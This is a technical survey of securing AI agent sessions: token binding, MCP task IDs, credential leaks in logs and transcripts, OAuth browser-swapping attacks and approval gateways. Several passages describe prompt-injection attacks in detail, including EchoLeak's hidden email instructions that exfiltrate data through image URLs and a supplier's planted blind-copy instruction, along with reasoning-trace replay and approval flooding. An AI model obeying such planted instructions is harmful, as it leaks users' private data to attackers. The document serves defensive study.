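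The theorem does not show that the approved request is what the user wanted. Ma and Schmid also ran AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text is planted to redirect an agent. Attacks succeeded in 31.48% of 629 cases without a defence and in four cases with SecureClaw. Three of the four involved a wrong principal or missing context, and in the other the agent applied a permitted action to the wrong object. The executor had carried out exactly the requests that the policy allowed. These tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates may differ for current models, but with any model a policy can approve a request that the user did not want.

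Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) identify a related limit in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*. Their agent produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a request satisfies a policy without revealing the private facts behind it. They stress that a valid proof does not show that the agent then carried out the same request. SecureClaw closes this gap by having one component check and execute the request, provided that no other route to the outside service exists. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández describe their security arguments as informal sketches, and their prototype implements only part of the scheme.

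Ma and Schmid also restrict who can read a result, but with an access check instead of encryption. Their gateway keeps sensitive results and gives the agent a reference ID and a short summary. It stores the caller, session, expiry time and permitted destinations with each ID, and only trusted components can exchange the ID for the full text. Because the record includes the session, it can be used to distinguish between sessions of the same user, which a check of the user alone cannot do.

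### Proxies, dropped connections and stored keys

The schemes for binding requests fail in different circumstances:

| Situation | DPoP | Certificate-bound token | Connection-bound token |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker copies only the token | Server refuses | Server refuses | Server refuses |
| An attacker copies the token and a used proof | Server refuses if it tracks `jti`; otherwise **accepts for a short time** | There is no separate proof to copy | Server refuses on any other connection |
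| An attacker steals the token and the private key | **Server accepts** | **Server accepts** | **Server accepts** |
| A distant proxy ends the TLS connection | Works, but the proxy can change the body | Works only if the server trusts the proxy's report of the certificate | **Outside the draft's scope** |
| The connection drops during a long task | The next request has its own proof anyway | The client reconnects with the same certificate | The client reconnects and signs a new proof |

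Many companies put a load balancer or content delivery network in front of their servers, so the fourth row may be decisive. Krishnan and colleagues deliberately exclude distant proxies, because a server that relied on a proxy to report the exporter value would be trusting the proxy instead of checking the connection. They suggest HTTP Message Signatures for those routes, since a signature over the request's contents remains valid after passing through the proxy.

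Reconnection is harmless if the server ties only the token to the connection. If it tied the task to the connection too, a brief network failure would cut the employee off from the finished summary. Okutomi limits each acceptance to one connection and requires any design that continues a session on another connection to authenticate the session's state again.

A certificate may expire before a task finishes. Krishnan and colleagues suggest certificates that last an hour or less, to limit the damage from a stolen key, but some of the jobs that MCP added tasks to support run for several hours. If the server recorded the certificate's hash as the task's owner, the ownership check would fail after the first renewal, just as it would with an expiring token. The server should record the stable identity named in the certificate, or a separate session key that outlasts the certificate.

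The session key, like a saved verifier, has to survive a restart. Storing it in hardware is safer, because someone who copies the disk does not get the key. If results are encrypted, losing the decryption key also makes saved replies unreadable.

Hardware offers much less protection if an attacker takes over the host program. Fett and colleagues point out that malicious code that cannot extract a key can still use it to sign requests while the client is online. A sidecar has the same weakness if it signs whatever the host sends it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, observe that signing with a key proves possession of it, but not who is operating an agent or which code it is running. They propose a cryptographic proof that the agent is running a registered program.

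Other designs leave this problem out of scope. In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) describe a design that checks signed operations wherever an agent exchanges prompts, data or tool calls with other components. They assume that attackers cannot corrupt the software doing the checks. If that assumption fails on one machine, the server at the other end still verifies each operation, so the attacker can do only what that application's policy allows. This does little to protect tool results, because the policy allows the host program to collect and decrypt the results of every session it runs.

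## What leaks through logs, referrers and transcripts

Software routinely copies identifiers and results into logs, browser histories and saved conversations. Someone who reads such a copy may find the content itself, or only a handle that they must still redeem at a server. A per-call secret, a caller check and a private key can each, in different circumstances, stop that person from redeeming the handle, but none of them protects content that has already been copied.

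### How authorization codes leak from a browser

OAuth puts the authorization code in a web address. When a browser loads an image or follows a link from a page, it can send that page's address to the other site in the `Referer` header (the standard misspells the word). Suppose the photo printer shows its welcome page at the redirect address, with the code still attached, and the page includes an advertisement. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that the advertiser's server then receives the full address and can extract the code. They advise developers to keep outside links and third-party content off that page, and to send it with the header `Referrer-Policy: no-referrer`, which stops the browser from sending the `Referer` header.

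Browsers now remove most of this leak by default. Unless a site chooses another policy, they apply one called `strict-origin-when-cross-origin`, which gives other sites only the origin (the scheme, host name and port):

```
page address:                  https://printer.example/callback?code=abcd

sent to another site:          https://printer.example/
sent to the same origin:       https://printer.example/callback?code=abcd
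sent to an unencrypted site:   nothing
```

The printing service's own server still receives the full address with every image and script the page requests from it, so the code can appear several times in that server's log. A site can also choose a weaker referrer policy. A third-party script running inside the page can read the address without a `Referer` header.

Referrer policies don't affect the other copies of the address. The browser may save it in its history, and the user may paste it into a support request. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that an attacker might also find a code in the logs of proxy servers and operating systems, and such logs were the reason for PKCE's `S256` method. The real client has usually redeemed a code by the time someone finds it there, and PKCE makes an unused code useless to anyone without the verifier. An access token in an address has neither protection,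 so Lodderstedt and colleagues forbid clients from putting one in a query string.

### Task IDs in headers and saved files

MCP clients send all their messages to one address per server, so task IDs stay out of web addresses. The July 2026 version puts them in a header instead. Model Context Protocol's proposal on HTTP headers requires clients to copy certain fields out of each message, so that load balancers, proxies and monitoring tools can use them without reading the body. For most tool calls the `Mcp-Name` header contains the tool's name. For the three task methods, Chang and McCaffrey require it to contain the task ID. A host program checking on the contract summary would send something like this:

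```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: summaries.example
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tasks/get
Mcp-Name: 786512e2-9e0d-44bd-8f29-789f320fe840
```

HTTPS encrypts these lines on the network, but every program at a point where the encryption ends can read and record them. A twenty-minute task checked every five seconds can leave about 240 log entries with the same ID. The proposal's designers considered putting the fields in the address instead, which is arguably worse because, as they noted, servers typically log address paths by default.

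The same proposal tells server developers not to copy passwords, tokens or personal data into headers, because headers are visible to intermediaries and logging systems. That warning covers the optional headers a developer creates by marking a tool's parameters, but doesn't mention `Mcp-Name`. Because the Tasks extension lets a server treat the task ID as a bearer token, a developer can follow both documents exactly and still end up with a working credential in `Mcp-Name`, which is designed for other software to read. The optional headers create a similar risk for other handles. If the developer of a shopping tool marked `basket_id` so that a load balancer could route by it, every compliant client would have to copy each basket's ID into a header.

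Task IDs also accumulate on disk, where the Model Context Protocol guide tells client developers to keep them. The caller check would normally make a copied ID harmless, but the credentials for passing that check may be on the same disk. *Blacklight* (2026), a study by the security firm SpecterOps of the files that AI agents leave behind, reports that the authentication files of the coding tools Codex and Claude Code may contain access and refresh tokens. Someone who copied a user's whole home directory could get the task ID, the token and any saved verifier, and would lack only a key held in hardware.

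Developers sometimes publish such credentials themselves. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

### Transcripts, debugging output and subagents

Agent transcripts contain both handles and content, and many are public. *AgentLogs* (2026) collected 635,886 sessions that GitHub's cloud agent had run on public repositories, with about 75.6 million log entries. Strangers can read this output, though most of it may be harmless.

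*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) gives an idea of how often published transcripts contain something sensitive. Some AI companies return a model's hidden reasoning to the client as an encrypted block, and the client sends the block back with its next request so that the company doesn't have to store it. People who publish their sessions often leave these blocks in. Until mid-2026 the blocks were not tied to a user or a conversation, so a stranger could submit someone else's block in a new conversation and get a model to repeat the reasoning inside.

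The researchers did this with 6,708 public sessions and found at least one sensitive item in 328 (4.9%). Sessions from real users, as opposed to benchmark runs, yielded 62 distinct API keys, 33 passwords and 24 access tokens. Of 704 items recovered from the hidden reasoning in those sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. A recurring cause was a request to clean up the session before sharing it, which led the model to list in its reasoning the secrets it had to remove. The companies blocked the attack after the researchers reported the problem.

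This is the closest documented case to the failure that session binding is meant to prevent. The encrypted block contained the content itself, but for a stranger it worked as a handle, because only the company's servers could decrypt it and they did so for anyone who submitted it. Two of the paper's proposed repairs concern binding. A company could put the user's and conversation's identifiers inside the protected block and reject it anywhere else, much as MCP's `requestState` can include the principal. Or it could keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the client a random ID. According to the paper, storage on the server rules out replay altogether, but that is true only if the server also checks who presents the ID, since users would publish the IDs in their transcripts just as they published the blocks.

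Debugging output is another common source of leaks. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. It found 1,371 security issues caused by carelessness rather than malice, and 1,007 of these (73.5%) came from scripts that printed or logged a credential. Agent software captures printed output, which in an ordinary program would go to the developer's screen, and adds it to the model's context. The credential then becomes part of the transcript, and a later question can make the model repeat it.

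An agent can also put too much into the prompt it writes for a subagent. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) ran 1,000 scenarios on each of five models, with one agent delegating work to another. It counted a leak whenever a message contained a sensitive detail the task did not require. Messages between the agents leaked in 68.8% of runs and final answers in 27.2%.

These rates need some caution because the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, and a separate test of four agent frameworks found rates of only 28% to 35% for messages between agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacks included in the main test, but their own breakdown shows a rate of 69.3% in the runs without attacks. The finding that messages leaked more often than answers is more reliable than the rates themselves, since it held for every model. Binding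 would not have reduced either rate, because the agent that wrote the message was entitled to the data.

### Data that leaves in a web address

An agent can also send data out by writing it into a URL. If a model's answer includes an image whose URL ends in `?d=61400`, the user's browser requests the image as soon as the host program displays the answer, and the image's server receives the number. A referrer policy doesn't prevent this because the data is in the requested URL.

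The security firm Aim Security demonstrated a data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025 and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An attacker sent the victim an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot later read the email while answering a question, the instructions could make it put data from the victim's files into an image address, which the browser fetched without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw.

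Tool calls can leak data in a similar way, because an agent may include private details in a search query or a request to an outside service. In a smaller test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, agents sent unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. A verifier cannot prevent this leak, because the right session collected the result before the data left. The host program can refuse to load images from unknown sites and ask the user before it sends data to a new destination.

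### A payroll query in four logs

Suppose a payroll manager asks an agent for a colleague's salary. The payroll server has to consult several systems, so it creates a task and later returns the figure, 61,400. The host program uses the PKCE-style construction, sending a challenge with the call and the verifier with each check. A technician who can read logs but has no right to see salaries finds one of these entries:

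```
(a)  Mcp-Method=tasks/get   Mcp-Name=786512e2-...
(b)  task=786512e2-...      challenge=E9Melhoa...
(c)  task=786512e2-...      verifier=dBjftJeZ...
(d)  task=786512e2-...      result=61400
```

A load balancer that records headers would produce entry (a). A program would produce entry (b) if it recorded the original call and the server's first reply, (c) if it recorded the bodies of later requests, and (d) if it recorded the final reply.

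The table assumes that the task is still on the server and that the technician has an account there but not the manager's access token or private key. Each column describes a server that uses only that column's protection. In the last column, the server has tied the task itself to the manager's key.

| The log contains | No binding | Per-call secret | Caller check | Key-bound request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
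| (a) Task ID | **The salary** | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| (b) Task ID and challenge | **The salary** | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| (c) Task ID and verifier | **The salary** | **The salary** | Nothing | Nothing |
| (d) Salary | **The salary** | **The salary** | **The salary** | **The salary** |

The verifier therefore helps only in the first two cases. In case (c), a hash chain would also protect the task if the server had already accepted the logged value. If the log also included the manager's access token, the technician could pass the caller check until the token expired, and only the private key would keep them out.

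Case (c) may be less common than the table suggests. A program that records the body of each `tasks/get` request will often record the reply too, so the technician can read the salary without the verifier. The verifier mainly protects against logs that contain only headers, which is a good reason to send it in the message body, as the construction does. Moving it to a header would turn every entry of type (a) into type (c).

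The cases also differ in how long the exposure lasts. If the task has a lifetime of one hour and the server then deletes it, a technician who reads the log the next morning gets nothing from (a), (b) or (c), whatever the binding. The Tasks extension permits this deletion but does not require it. The salary in (d) stays readable for as long as anyone keeps the log.

Recording a hash in place of the content doesn't protect content that is easy to guess. PKCE can safely publish its challenge, a hash of the verifier, because the verifier is hard to guess. The trace format in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) has an optional field for a SHA-256 hash of a tool's arguments. The main argument of a payroll query might be a six-digit employee number, and a technician who knew the format could hash all million possibilities in about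 a second and see which one matched. A hashed salary could be recovered the same way. A keyed hash, such as an HMAC, would protect the employee number if the key stayed out of the log.

### Returning handles in place of content

If a tool returns a handle instead of the data, the leak moves from row (d) to row (a), where any of the three protections works. The payroll server could store the salary and return an identifier such as `sal_7f3k`. If the manager only wanted a payslip, the model could pass that identifier to the payslip tool. The tool would redeem it from the payroll server under the manager's authority, and the salary would never enter the transcript.

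*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) applies this idea to whole conversations. The software runs on the user's machine and replaces file paths, email addresses and credentials with placeholders before the conversation goes to the AI company. When the model calls a tool, the software puts the real values back. In a test of 200 synthetic tasks with four models, crude labels such as "PATH" cut the success rate to 2.5%, because they didn't show what kind of file or address they replaced. Placeholders that kept the shape of a path or a key gave success rates between 89.5% and 100%, compared with 93.5% to 100% for the real values. Xia and Park do not promise that the software will recognise every sensitive value.

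A placeholder is enough when the model only has to pass a value along. If the user asks about the value, the server can sometimes answer without returning it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where the Evidence Lives* on records of agent runs that an engineer might need for repairs. Their agents handled data for several invented customers and sometimes used the wrong customer's data. To find that mistake, an engineer needs to know whether the data matches the requested customer, but not who the customer is.

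An automatic repair program fixed all 210 faulty runs when the exported record stated only the results of such comparisons, but only 140 after ordinary pattern-based redaction. The redacted records were also less private. A search still found the customer's identity in 163 of 240, partly because it survived in encoded form, while the same search found no identities in the comparisons. However, the study's repair program and comparisons were designed around the same faults. A second program, written independently, fixed 39 of 42 cases with the comparisons and all 42 with consistent pseudonyms.

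In the same way, a payroll server could tell the model whether a salary is above the limit for its grade. But seventeen yes-or-no comparisons with well-chosen amounts are enough to determine any whole-number salary below 131,072, so the server would have to limit such questions. Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness in row counts. Until they removed the counts, someone who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of 240 runs under all 15 export methods.

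The model can't answer some requests without reading the content. If the manager asks whether the colleague's pay is fair given her experience, the model has to read the figure, and a handle no longer protects it.

### Redaction, short lifetimes and encrypted storage

Once content is in a transcript, its owner has to protect the copies. Redaction works best where the data moves, and a filter on the final answer covers only one route. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, such a filter cut leaks in answers by 98% but had no effect on leaks in messages between agents. A prototype that also redacted those messages reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% of runs, but task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In most of the lost tasks, the agents had a legitimate need to share the data.

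Companies also scan their files and logs for secrets that have already leaked. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that these scanners examine stored files, so they can miss a secret that an agent reveals in temporary output that nobody saves in a form they can read.

Short lifetimes suit handles and credentials better than content, because a token is useless once it expires, while last year's salary is still private. The equivalent for content is deleting transcripts and logs sooner, but that removes only the copies the owner controls. Chen and colleagues found that credentials removed from 107 original code repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies. The owners could have cancelled those credentials, but leaked content such as a salary can't be revoked.

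Encrypted storage protects a transcript from someone who steals a disk or a backup, but not from a technician whose log viewer decrypts each entry on request. The encrypted reasoning blocks failed in a similar way, because the service holding the key decrypted them for the wrong people. The payroll transcript therefore needs the caller check too. Before the log viewer decrypts an entry, it should check that the technician is on the list of people allowed to see salaries.

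## When an attacker starts the request and someone else completes it

PKCE makes a leaked authorization code useless to everyone except whoever started the login. If an attacker started the login and tricked someone else into approving it, the attacker's session holds the verifier and can use the code.

### Browser swapping

OAuth clients also use a random value called `state`. The client puts it in the authorization request, the authorization server returns it with the authorization code, and the client uses it to check that the browser delivering the response is the one that started the login. This stops an attacker from inserting their own authorization code into a victim's browser.

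Primbs, in *Browser-Swapping Attacks*, shows how an attacker can get past both `state` and PKCE by moving a login to another browser and back. Against the photo-printing website, the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker opens the website and starts a login. The website creates a `state` value and a verifier, stores both with the attacker's browser session, and sends the browser to the authorization server with the `state` value and the challenge.
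2. The attacker copies the address of that request and sends it to the victim as a link.
3. The victim opens the link. The authorization server and the website it names are both genuine. The victim approves, or sees no prompt because they approved the same website earlier.
4. The server sends the victim's browser to the website with a code and the attacker's `state` value. The victim's session has no such value, so the website shows an error. It never redeems the code, which stays valid.
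5. The attacker gets hold of the address of that error page and opens it in their own browser. The `state` value now matches, and the website redeems the code with the verifier from step 1. The attacker now has a session logged in as the victim.

One of Primbs's slides reads "PKCE protects the attacker!" The server has tied the authorization code to the attacker's challenge, so anyone else who finds the code first cannot redeem it.

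A DPoP key has the same weakness, because the client creates the key pair for the attacker's session. Even if the authorization server ties the victim's code to the public key, the client still signs the proof in step 5 with the matching private key.

### From a formal model to a phishing campaign

Connect2id's *Protecting OAuth code flows against browser-swap attacks* traces the attack to 2022. The OpenID Foundation had commissioned a formal analysis of FAPI, a stricter profile of OAuth developed for banking. In such an analysis, researchers define exactly what an attacker can do and then try to prove the protocol secure. One attacker in the FAPI 2.0 model could read authorization responses, which is enough for step 5.

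The project's discussion page, *Browser swap attack explained on 2022-09-28* (2022), records the search for a defence. The analysts first proposed that clients should refuse any code they had already seen, so that the victim's failed visit in step 4 would use up the code. A participant objected that client software often runs on many machines that don't share a record of codes. The analysts then concluded that only new browser features could stop the attack. They recommended removing that attacker from the model, so that the security proof no longer had to cover the attack even though it remained possible.

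Primbs, of the German security company SySS and the University of Tübingen, presented the attack at an IETF meeting in November 2025. *Browser-Swapping* (Primbs, 2025), a message to the working group's mailing list, proposed adding defences to OAuth 2.1. In the discussion that followed, he reported that browser swapping had affected six of the last ten OAuth clients he had tested. The other four did not check `state` at all, which left them open to a simpler attack.

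Those ten clients are weak evidence about OAuth software in general. They came from one tester's work for paying customers, and even a random sample of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 88%. Only one test found a client whose users might share the address containing the code. The others apparently depended on a different leak, such as access to logs.

Critics on the list replied that such leaks rarely help an attacker. Browsers no longer send the code to other sites by default, and developers who follow the original OAuth standard already redirect the browser to an address without the code. Most codes expire within a minute, while logs usually leak later, through support tickets or badly secured archives. Anyone who can read logs as they are written already has privileged access.

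Primbs answered that read-only access to a monitoring system should not be enough to take over any user's account. A script could search the logs every minute, and the standard lets a code stay valid for ten minutes. That is a fair point about badly configured servers, but it isn't evidence that criminals had any reason to carry out the attack.

A month later, Push Security reported a phishing campaign that did not need logs, and named it ConsentFix. A fake "verify you are human" page sent victims to a genuine Microsoft login for Azure CLI, a command-line program for managing Microsoft's cloud services. Azure CLI waits for the response at `localhost`, an address that refers to the browser's own machine. But the attacker was running Azure CLI on a different machine, so the victim's browser showed a connection error, with the code still in the address bar. The fake page then asked the victim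 to paste in the address.

According to Connect2id, Microsoft could not distinguish these requests from legitimate logins. The campaign is evidence against much of the critics' argument, because the victim hands over the code within seconds and no browser default prevents it.

### Keeping the code out of the address

The proposed remedies either keep the code out of places where an attacker might get it or shorten the time in which it works.

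| Remedy | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error page | The client moves the browser to an address without the code | The client is not running on the victim's machine, as in ConsentFix |
| `fragment` response | The code follows a `#` in the address, a part that browsers don't send to servers | The victim can still copy it from the address bar |
| `form_post` response | The browser submits the code in the body of a message | Phone apps that the operating system opens with an address cannot receive it |
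| Cancelling the code | The client tells the authorization server about a code it has refused | The client never receives the code, as in ConsentFix |
| Shorter lifetime | The code expires within seconds | An automated attack may be fast enough |

For websites and desktop programs, `form_post` looks like the best of these because it keeps the code out of the address bar and most logs. However, the attacker can edit the request before sending the link to ask for the code in the address instead. Primbs therefore wants authorization servers to enforce the response method that each client expects. Websites would also have to let browsers send the cookie containing `state` with a form submitted from another site, which some critics thought would weaken a defence against more common attacks.

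A website could use PKCE to cancel a code that the victim's browser delivers with the wrong `state`. The website could try to redeem the code with a different verifier, and the server could cancel the code when the check failed. But anyone who copied an honest user's code could then make that user's login fail by submitting the code with a wrong verifier. Hardt and colleagues warn of a similar problem with revoking tokens after an invalid request.

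The OAuth 2.1 draft of 3 September 2026 does not adopt Primbs's proposals. It still puts the authorization code in the URL by default, keeps the ten-minute lifetime, and blocks reuse of a code only after someone has successfully redeemed it. A new section covers consent phishing, in which an attacker registers their own client and asks the victim to approve it. The draft advises showing users which party registered the client, but this would not have exposed ConsentFix, which used Microsoft's own client. Operators can shorten code lifetimes without waiting for the standard, and Connect2id suggests less than 10 to 20 seconds.

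### A link that the wrong person opens

Browser swapping works only if the authorization code gets back to the attacker. An agent's tool server can remove that obstacle by finishing the login itself and storing the resulting token under the account of whoever made the tool call.

Suppose the trip-planning agent calls a tool that needs the employee's calendar, which another company hosts. The tool server can use the Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) URL mode to send the host program a web address for the employee to open. The employee logs in to the calendar service in a browser, and the tool server, acting as the OAuth client, receives the authorization code and exchanges it for a calendar token. MCP introduced this mode so that credentials would not pass through the host's MCP client. The mode does not change the host's own access token for the tool server.

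Suppose an attacker with their own account on the tool server makes the same call. The attacker's host program receives the link, and the attacker sends it to the employee. The employee recognises both companies and approves. The tool server then stores the employee's calendar token under the attacker's account. The attacker's agent can now read the calendar with valid calls, and every result reaches the session that requested it.

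*Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni et al., 2026) calls this cross-user session fixation. It arises when an app opens a login in a browser that has no session with the OAuth client, so the client identifies the user by a value in the link. A desktop host program can easily create that situation. PKCE does not help, because the victim's browser carries both the request and the response, and the verifier matches the challenge.

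The draft's July revision, IETF's *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2026), requires the client to ensure that the user who starts a flow also completes it. The client must check this before it exchanges the code. A tool server could compare two identities:

```
user in the access token on the tool call:     u-902  (attacker)
user logged in to the tool server's website:   u-417  (employee)
result: discard the code and store no calendar token
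```

If the browser isn't logged in at the tool server, the server has to ask for a login. It also has to make the comparison when the browser returns from the calendar service. If it checked only when someone opened the first link, the attacker could open that link, copy the calendar service's login address it leads to, and send that address to the employee. With the later check, the attacker again needs a leaked code.

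The July 2026 version of MCP lets a server ask the user for something only while it is handling a request from the host. Descope argues that this closes a phishing route, because every prompt a user sees now follows from something they started. That is true of prompts in the user's own host program, but an attacker can still have their own agent start a request, which satisfies the rule, and then email the resulting link to someone else.

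### A malicious tool that takes another tool's login

Agent platforms often connect each user to many outside services, and some let the public contribute tools. Würtele and colleagues describe how a malicious tool can exploit this:

1. A user chooses to connect the malicious tool. The platform records the choice and sends the browser to the tool's authorization server, which the attacker runs.
2. The attacker's server immediately redirects the browser to an honest service, such as the calendar, using the platform's genuine client ID and the `state` value from the first request.
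3. The calendar service issues a code, possibly without a prompt because the user has approved the platform before.
4. The platform receives the code. Its records say that the user is connecting the malicious tool, so it sends the code to the attacker's server for redemption.
5. The attacker inserts the code into their own calendar connection on the platform, which attaches the user's calendar to the attacker's account.

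PKCE does not prevent this either. The attacker can start the connection from step 5 before step 2, copy its challenge, and put that challenge in the step 2 redirect. The platform then holds the matching verifier when the attacker inserts the stolen code.

The draft's usual remedy is a separate redirect address for each connection. This works only if the platform also compares the address that receives the response with the connection the user chose, and stops if they differ.

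Luo, a co-author of the draft, reports that more than 20 major vendors, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Samsung, were vulnerable to this kind of attack, and that more than 35 vendors were vulnerable to session fixation. These counts of known failures don't give a rate, but they show that experienced companies make both mistakes.

The IETF's July revision also describes a problem with brokers, which are services that manage logins for many apps. If a broker uses a single registration with the calendar service for all its apps, the calendar service cannot distinguish between them. After the user approves a legitimate agent app, a malicious app that uses the same broker can get access without prompting the user again. One remedy is to register each app separately, so that the user's approval covers only the app they approved.

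### When the user's own agent makes the call

An attacker can avoid all of these identity checks by getting the right session to make the request. The usual method is prompt injection, planting instructions in text that an agent will read.

Suppose the employee asks the contracts agent to review a supplier's offer and email a summary to a manager. The supplier has hidden a sentence in the offer telling the agent to look up what competing suppliers charge and send the supplier a blind copy of the email. If the model follows it, the host program makes a new verifier for the lookup, attaches the employee's access token, and signs the request with the session's key. The server confirms that the employee may read the competitors' contracts and returns the prices. The attack would still work even if the server encrypted the prices so that only this session could read them.

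Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy. It has authority from one party, and another party tricks it into using that authority. In Norm Hardy's standard example from 1988, a compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory, which also held a billing file. A user without access to that file told the compiler to write its debugging output there, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to the directory.

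The agent's case is harder to fix because the model reads the employee's request and the supplier's document as one text. A verifier or key can show which session sent a call, but not whether the employee's request or the supplier's document led to it. The host program can track untrusted text inside the agent, or it can ask a person to approve a consequential call before it runs.

### Approving the exact action

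Asking a person helps only if the attacker cannot fake the approval or use it for a different action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, take the second condition from European payment rules, which tie the code for an online payment to its amount and payee. Their system handles the email in the example like this:

1. The agent sends the proposed call to a gateway on another machine.
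2. As in SecureClaw, the gateway writes the whole call in a fixed form, with its principal and session, and hashes it.
3. The user's phone shows a description that the gateway has generated from the call. The agent's own explanation appears separately, with a warning that it may be false.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a message containing the hash and a single-use number with a private key that the agent cannot reach.
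5. The gateway executes its stored copy of the call, once.

A malicious host program could fake a confirmation under MCP's `requestState`, but here the gateway requires the phone's signature. The employee would also see the supplier's address among the recipients.

The description shown to the approver matters as much as the signature. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models whether to approve an email with a hidden blind copy. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the gateway's. Across a wider set of attacks, the gateway's description raised the models' detection rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the study does not show how often a busy employee would notice the extra address.

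MCP's ordinary confirmation forms do not provide this protection. In a test of the official Python SDK, a server requested confirmation for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another. The two forms were identical, and both payments went through after the user accepted. The MCP specification directs sensitive interactions to URL mode, which sends the user to a web page, but that page would protect the payment only if it showed the exact amount and payee and the server tied the approval to them.

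Software for building agents often fails to keep an approval tied to the action that was approved. Of the eight approval mechanisms the researchers could test, three kept the approved call unchanged, one did so only partly, and four let someone alter the call after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for example, executed whatever arguments were in the saved state when the run resumed, so anyone who could change that state could replace the approved action.

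A compromised agent can also keep asking for approval until the user gives in. None of the seven runtimes tested for this limited the number of requests, and in five of them the model could create 20 in a single turn. The gateway does limit requests, but flooding it still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with a simulated human approver. The separate phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted confirmation window on the agent's own machine, although such a window would not protect against an attacker who controlled that machine.

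Approval also covers only the calls that a policy selects. Few employees would tolerate a prompt for every lookup, so the policy would probably allow the search for competitors' prices without approval. Kodathala and colleagues exclude leaks through permitted reads from their threat model. If the employee had asked the agent to reply to the supplier, the phone would show the expected recipient, and the employee would have to read the whole message to find the prices.

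## What happens to a result once the model has read it

A verifier, an ownership check or a signature can ensure that only the payroll manager's session collects the colleague's salary of 61,400. Once the host program puts the figure into the model's context, the model can use it in every sentence and tool call for the rest of the session without redeeming anything further or involving the payroll server.

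The case for tracking information inside the agent is that one correctly delivered result can influence hundreds of later outputs, some of which go to people who aren't allowed to see salaries. Designers of binding schemes partly concede this. Rajagopalan and Rao's system signs every operation, but they leave the data that flows through prompts and context to separate work.

### One salary in three later outputs

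Suppose the manager also asks the agent to summarize the pay review for a department head, give the finance team a yes-or-no answer, and arrange a relocation allowance with an outside company. Everyone involved knows that the limit for the colleague's grade is 60,000 and that the allowance is a tenth of salary.

| Output | What the model writes | What the recipient can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Her pay is slightly above the limit for her grade" | A little over 60,000 |
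| Yes-or-no answer | "Yes" | More than 60,000 |
| Tool argument | `allowance=6140` | Exactly 61,400 |

An administrator can search the logs for a leaked task ID, and the payroll server can refuse or cancel it. Neither remedy works for these three leaks, because a search for `61400` finds none of them and the recipients already have the information.

A secret can also affect a model's replies in ways too diffuse for any reader to notice. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a random number to keep secret and then sent them ordinary, unrelated requests. The models refused every direct request for the number, but decoders trained on each model's replies recovered two-digit numbers every time from two of the models, and four-digit numbers 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6. The proposed explanation is that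 a model told to protect a value systematically avoids it, and this suppression leaves a pattern in what the model does write.

These are best-case results for the attacker, who has to know the length of the number. For two of the eight models, the attacker did no better than chance on numbers of four digits or more. The effect also depends on an instruction that names the protected value. With Opus 4.6, replacing a short instruction with a long confidentiality policy raised the accuracy per digit from 5% to 64%. Developers would naturally add an instruction to protect a sensitive salary, but doing so can make the salary easier to recover.

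### Noninterference

Computer scientists have had a definition of the missing guarantee since 1982. A program satisfies noninterference if changing its secret input does not change anything an unauthorised observer sees:

```
for all public inputs p and all secrets s1, s2:
    view(agent(p, s1)) = view(agent(p, s2))
```

Here `view` is the part of the agent's behaviour that the observer can see. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so for an agent the two sides must be equal as probability distributions. In the example, if the agent ran many times with a salary of 61,400 and many times with 48,000, the finance team would see "yes" in the first set and "no" in the second, so the agent fails. The manager's own screen doesn't count, because the manager is allowed to see the salary.

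The definition covers paraphrase, inference and the faint patterns that Fairoze and colleagues measured. It is also very strict, because it forbids giving the finance team the answer even if the company is happy for them to have it.

### How labels spread through a computation

Nobody can test every possible secret, so systems approximate noninterference with labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the usual scheme. Each piece of data has a confidentiality label, such as the set of people who may read it, and an integrity label, trusted or untrusted. When a program combines two values, only people who may read both can read the result, and the result is trusted only if both values were:

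```
salary             readers {manager, HR}                   trusted
relocation quote   readers {manager, relocation company}   untrusted
both combined      readers {manager}                       untrusted
```

The host checks these labels before each tool call. It won't send the combined text to the relocation company, which is not among the readers, or let untrusted data trigger a payment.

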